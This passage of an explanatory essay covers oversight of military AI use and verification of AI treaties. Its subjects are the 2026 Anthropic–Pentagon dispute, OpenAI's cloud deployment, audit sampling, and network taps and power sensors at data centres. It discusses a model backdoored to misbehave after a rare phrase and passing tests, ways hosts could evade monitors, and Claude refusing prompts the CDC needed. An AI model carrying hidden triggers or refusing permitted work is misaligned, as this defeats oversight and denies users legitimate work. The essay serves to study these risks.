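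The case for compulsory reporting is weak for AI on personal devices, because a determined criminal could avoid the detector and nearly all the people it reported would be innocent. It is stronger for a hospital's tablets or a company's laptops, where the organisation owns the devices, can tell its staff what it monitors, and can check an alarm without involving the police.

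## Checking AI use on classified and other closed networks

The owner of a classified military network can monitor everything on it, but hardly anyone else is allowed to, whereas a hospital that monitors its own tablets still answers to regulators and patients. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the Trump administration) showed how little an AI supplier can see of a classified network.

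### Two restrictions and no way to check them

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic supplied the models through partner companies' platforms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave well, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy.

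On Claude Gov, the second layer is much weaker. A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The third layer is only a contract. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was respecting those two restrictions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court in April, states that the company has "no back door or remote kill switch" once a model is running on a classified network. Its staff can't log in, monitor the model or change it. Anthropic engineers with security clearances may work on a deployed model only if the Pentagon gives them access and supervises them.

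Training is therefore the only one of the three layers that can stop a request on the Pentagon's network. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts the agency needed for its work. Anthropic and its partners then adapted the service. Trained refusals also work without a connection, but they depend on what the prompt looks like. A request to find patterns in 10,000 phone records looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to American protesters.

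### The Pentagon's case

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

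The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say in the matter. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, argued that the rules of the US military can't be in the hands of one company. This argument is serious because voters can remove a government that misuses AI, and courts can rule against it, but neither has much control over a supplier's usage policy. A commander in the middle of an operation also can't wait for a company's permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction.

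On 27 February Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress created this label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo on 2 March, writing that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

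In the California case, the government had by August backed away from the claim about interference after delivery and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic has to train and deliver a new one to replace it. The Pentagon could also detect any later alteration by comparing the running model's hash with that of the version it had tested.

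A hash can't show what a supplier trained into the model before delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. But a model trained to misbehave after one rare phrase could pass thousands of such tests. Every supplier's model carries that risk, so the government's case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted.

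Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage was that it could neither see nor change the deployed model, which also meant it couldn't check whether its restrictions were being followed.

### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the company challenged their use in separate courts. On 27 August the California court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the first law. The court left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

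The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered the second law. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust were enough to justify the designation. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

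On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government. In the meantime, the second designation keeps Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts.

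Neither ruling gives anyone a new way to check how the military uses AI. But the lawsuits forced both sides to describe the arrangement, including the risk scores that the supplier can't see, in public documents.

### What replaced Claude

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to others and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven Smart System, a command platform the military uses to choose targets, had switched months earlier, and its users now have OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake and wants several suppliers.

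In late October, Toh and Mullins were less sure that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cite press reports that the military had struggled to remove Claude from critical systems, though some of those reports date from March.

Using several models protects the Pentagon against losing any one of them, but it makes audits harder. If an analyst can send the same question to ChatGPT or Grok, an investigator needs the platform's records to find out which one answered. Maven belongs to Palantir, a data analysis company that licenses it to the military, so the investigator may also need Palantir's cooperation.

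### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement, with three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company supplies its models only through the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those in drones). It runs its own safety software, including classifiers it can update, and has staff with security clearances working on the deployment. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines.

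The table compares what the two suppliers can find out. The answers for OpenAI rely on the company's own description.

| | Anthropic, with Claude on a classified network | OpenAI, with its cloud deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | Knows only which model it delivered | Yes |
| Were the safeguards on? | No | Yes, because it runs them |
| How does the model behave in the field? | Only from the Pentagon's feedback | Through classifiers and cleared staff |
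| What was it used for? | No | In part |

OpenAI can see much more, but the last row depends on the wording of the contract. The contract allows the Pentagon to use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to use them intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, or to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. A classifier could detect that someone is asking about thousands of people. It probably couldn't determine whether those people are American, whether the search is deliberate, or whether a court has approved it. OpenAI's cleared staff would need to get those facts from the Pentagon.

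Other terms are much easier to check. In March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a term barring military intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, from using the service without a new agreement. OpenAI can enforce this by controlling who gets an account, without judging what anyone intends. It can enforce the ban on edge devices, such as drones, by never handing over the model. However, that ban doesn't cover every way of using AI in an attack. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, but a model in a data centre could still select a target and send its location to a weapon by radio.

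If OpenAI discovers a breach, it can end the contract. But the evidence would probably be classified, so its staff couldn't show it to the public or to colleagues without clearances.

Google also has a classified AI agreement with the Pentagon. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's newer agreements with AI companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. A supplier can learn less from the filters when the customer has more control over them.

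### Who could check instead

The Pentagon can answer most of an auditor's questions. It controls the network, and the monitor on Claude Gov was already scoring prompts there. An outside check therefore depends less on new technology than on finding someone who is allowed to read the records and is independent of the people who made them.

Suppliers' cleared engineers know the models best, but they work for companies that want to keep their contracts, and the Pentagon can withdraw the engineers' access.

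An inspector general, who investigates a government department from within, is better placed. The Pentagon's inspector general has a legal right to its records and could compare a prompt with the legal authorisation for the operation, which a supplier usually can't see. But the law lets the Secretary stop an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025.

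Members of Congress can request classified briefings, call witnesses and attach conditions to the budget, but they depend heavily on what the Pentagon tells them. The law behind the first designation required Hegseth to notify several committees and to establish that no milder measure would be enough. The California court found that his letters to the committees didn't describe any milder measures he had considered.

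An inspector general could use the risk scores to help choose which prompts to read. Suppose a network handles a million prompts a month. If the inspector general read 3,000 at random and found no violations, there could still be as many as about 1,000 unlawful prompts that month. Also reading the 3,000 prompts with the highest scores would make them more likely to find the obvious cases. The random sample would still be necessary, because the monitor may give a low score to a harmful request that looks routine.

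This works only if the network keeps the prompts, and the general rules on computer security don't clearly require that. US national security systems draw their security measures from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The catalogue requires each audit record to show what type of event occurred, when and where, its source and outcome, and who was involved. The organisation that runs the system decides which events to log and how long to keep the records. An entry showing that an analyst used the model at 14:15 and got an answer could satisfy these rules without including the text of the prompt or the answer.

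The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI's contract cites, requires rigorous testing under realistic conditions before deployment. These tests can show how a weapon is likely to behave, but not what someone later used it for. The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, so it doesn't help check later use either.

Congress could close much of this gap by requiring operators of classified networks to keep prompts, answers and risk scores for a fixed period, and by giving the inspector general a copy that the operators can't edit. Such an archive would be very valuable to a spy, but the Pentagon could reduce the danger by keeping it on the same network under separate keys and deleting everything outside the sample after a few months.

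### Checking a rival's data centre

An inspector general investigates people within the same government, but rival states that sign an AI treaty share no such official, and neither will let the other read its prompts. Researchers have therefore proposed observing a data centre from outside its processors, with equipment that doesn't depend on the owner's chips or software.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection programmes. The layers overlap so that a state would have to defeat several of them to cheat. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but that many of the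 technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

One of the monitoring devices is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. A tap for a treaty could work like this:

1. The host and the inspectors list every cable that leaves a group of servers, and seal all other connections.
2. On each cable, a splitter diverts a little of the light in the fibre to a recorder. The recorder can't send anything back into the network.
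3. The recorder hashes all the traffic and saves a random sample in encrypted form. The sample stays at the site, and the inspectors receive only the hashes.
4. The inspectors later choose some of the saved messages. The host unlocks them inside a sealed computer that both sides have examined. It re-runs the declared model on the prompts and reports only whether the answers match.

Storage would not be a problem for text. Saving one message in 5,000 from a data centre that sends out a terabyte a day would take up only 200 megabytes a day.

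The re-run would also expose a host who had the approved model write a harmless substitute for the log, because the tap records the answer that left the servers. But this works only if the tap covers every exit, and the host could lay another cable, use a radio link or carry disks out of the building. If the servers encrypt their traffic, the host also has to give the sealed computer the right keys.

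A tap can help to show that a site runs only declared models, but even a perfect one can't show whether the orders the site wrote were lawful. Someone would have to read the orders to determine that.

### Limiting the connection

A treaty could limit how much traffic passes between groups of chips instead of recording it. This would suit an agreement that lets a site use AI models but not train new ones, because training needs far more communication between chips than use does.

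Suppose each group of servers has a connection of one gigabit per second to the others, or 125 megabytes per second. That is enough for 62,500 answers of 2 kilobytes every second. To train a model with 100 billion weights across several groups in the usual way, the groups have to exchange an update for every weight at each step. At 2 bytes per weight:

100,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes

200 gigabytes / 125 megabytes per second = 1,600 seconds

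One step would therefore take about 27 minutes for the exchange alone, and 100,000 steps would take about five years.

New training methods weaken this limit. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported in *DiLoCo* that groups of chips could train a small language model together while communicating 500 times less. If the large model allowed the same saving, the exchange would take less than four days in total. A treaty would therefore need a much lower limit or regular revisions. It would also need to keep each group small, since the limit doesn't affect training within a single group.

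### Power and heat

The other type of monitoring device measures physical signals such as power consumption. An H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts. Nearly all of this becomes heat, which gives inspectors a second measurement. If the cooling water warms by 10 degrees Celsius as it passes through the building, the required flow is:

7,000,000 watts / (4,186 joules per litre per degree × 10 degrees) ≈ 167 litres per second

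A host who tampered with the electricity meter would also have to falsify the water's flow or temperature. A hidden group of 1,000 GPUs would add up to 700 kilowatts to both the electrical power measurement and the measurement of heat carried by the water.

Power use can also indicate what type of work the chips are doing. In training, thousands of chips compute together, then wait together while they exchange updates. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that this made its data centre's power demand jump by tens of megawatts at once. When people are using a model, demand follows their requests and has no such common rhythm. Meta wasn't trying to hide this pattern, but a host that was could run meaningless calculations during the pauses to keep demand steady.

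These sensors reveal less than a network tap, but their readings can still be sensitive. If a military data centre suddenly uses twice as much power at night, a rival may guess that an operation is about to begin. The host might therefore agree to report only weekly totals, or to let a sealed device report only whether the measurements exceed an agreed limit.

None of these devices is reliable without inspectors on site. Inspectors can count the chips, check the seals and look for cables that aren't on the list. They can also interview the staff, who may know about a second data centre that no sensor at the first one can detect.

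### A green light and a red light

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same conflict between proof and secrecy. If a country promises to dismantle a nuclear weapon, inspectors want to know that the container they are shown holds a real one. Measuring the container's radiation in detail would help them check, but it would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design.

The United Kingdom and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the treaty against their spread forbids Britain to help other countries build them. The two countries developed an information barrier, a device that measures an object's radiation without revealing the measurement. It shows a green light if the measurement meets agreed criteria and a red light if it doesn't. In 2009 they rehearsed an inspection in Norway, using radioactive cobalt in place of a weapon. Norway played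 the nuclear state, and Britain sent the inspectors.

The host fears that such a device secretly stores the measurement, while the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. One solution is to build several identical copies. The inspectors randomly choose one for the measurement and another to take home and dismantle. The copy that has been near the weapon never leaves the site. Rigging any of the copies risks discovery because the inspectors might take a rigged one home, and they certainly will if the host has rigged them all.

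The sealed computer in the network tap design is an information barrier for AI. It reads secret prompts and weights but outputs only "match" or "no match". States could choose its hardware at random in the same way, so they would depend less on a chip maker's certificate.

The comparison is less helpful for checking how a model is used. Plutonium emits radiation that its owner can't alter, and both sides can agree in advance on what to look for. No equally measurable property distinguishes an unlawful prompt from a lawful one. A second model inside the sealed computer could sort the prompts, but the two states would first have to agree on its instructions and accept its mistakes. The host can also copy a model to a disk before the inspectors arrive, whereas a weapon is a single object that stays in its container.

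### Drones and handsets

Baker and colleagues limit their study to AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. A site of that size needs a large building, thick power cables and a cooling system. It also stays in one place, so inspectors can return to it.

A handset running a small model draws a few watts, far too little to notice on a building's electricity meter. It can work without sending anything over a network, so there may be no traffic to tap, and limiting its bandwidth would be pointless. An army may have tens of thousands of handsets and drones in places where no inspector can go, and revealing their locations would help its opponent.

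Taps and sensors could still cover the data centre where an army trains or adapts the models for its drones. Once a model is on a drone, auditors have to rely on evidence from the drone itself. The drone could attest its software before take-off and carry a sealed recorder, like the ones in automated cars, that logs each change of mode and each human approval. Investigators could read the recorder after the drone returned. An attack drone that explodes on its target destroys its recorder, so the entries survive only if the drone has already sent them by radio, which enemy jamming may prevent.
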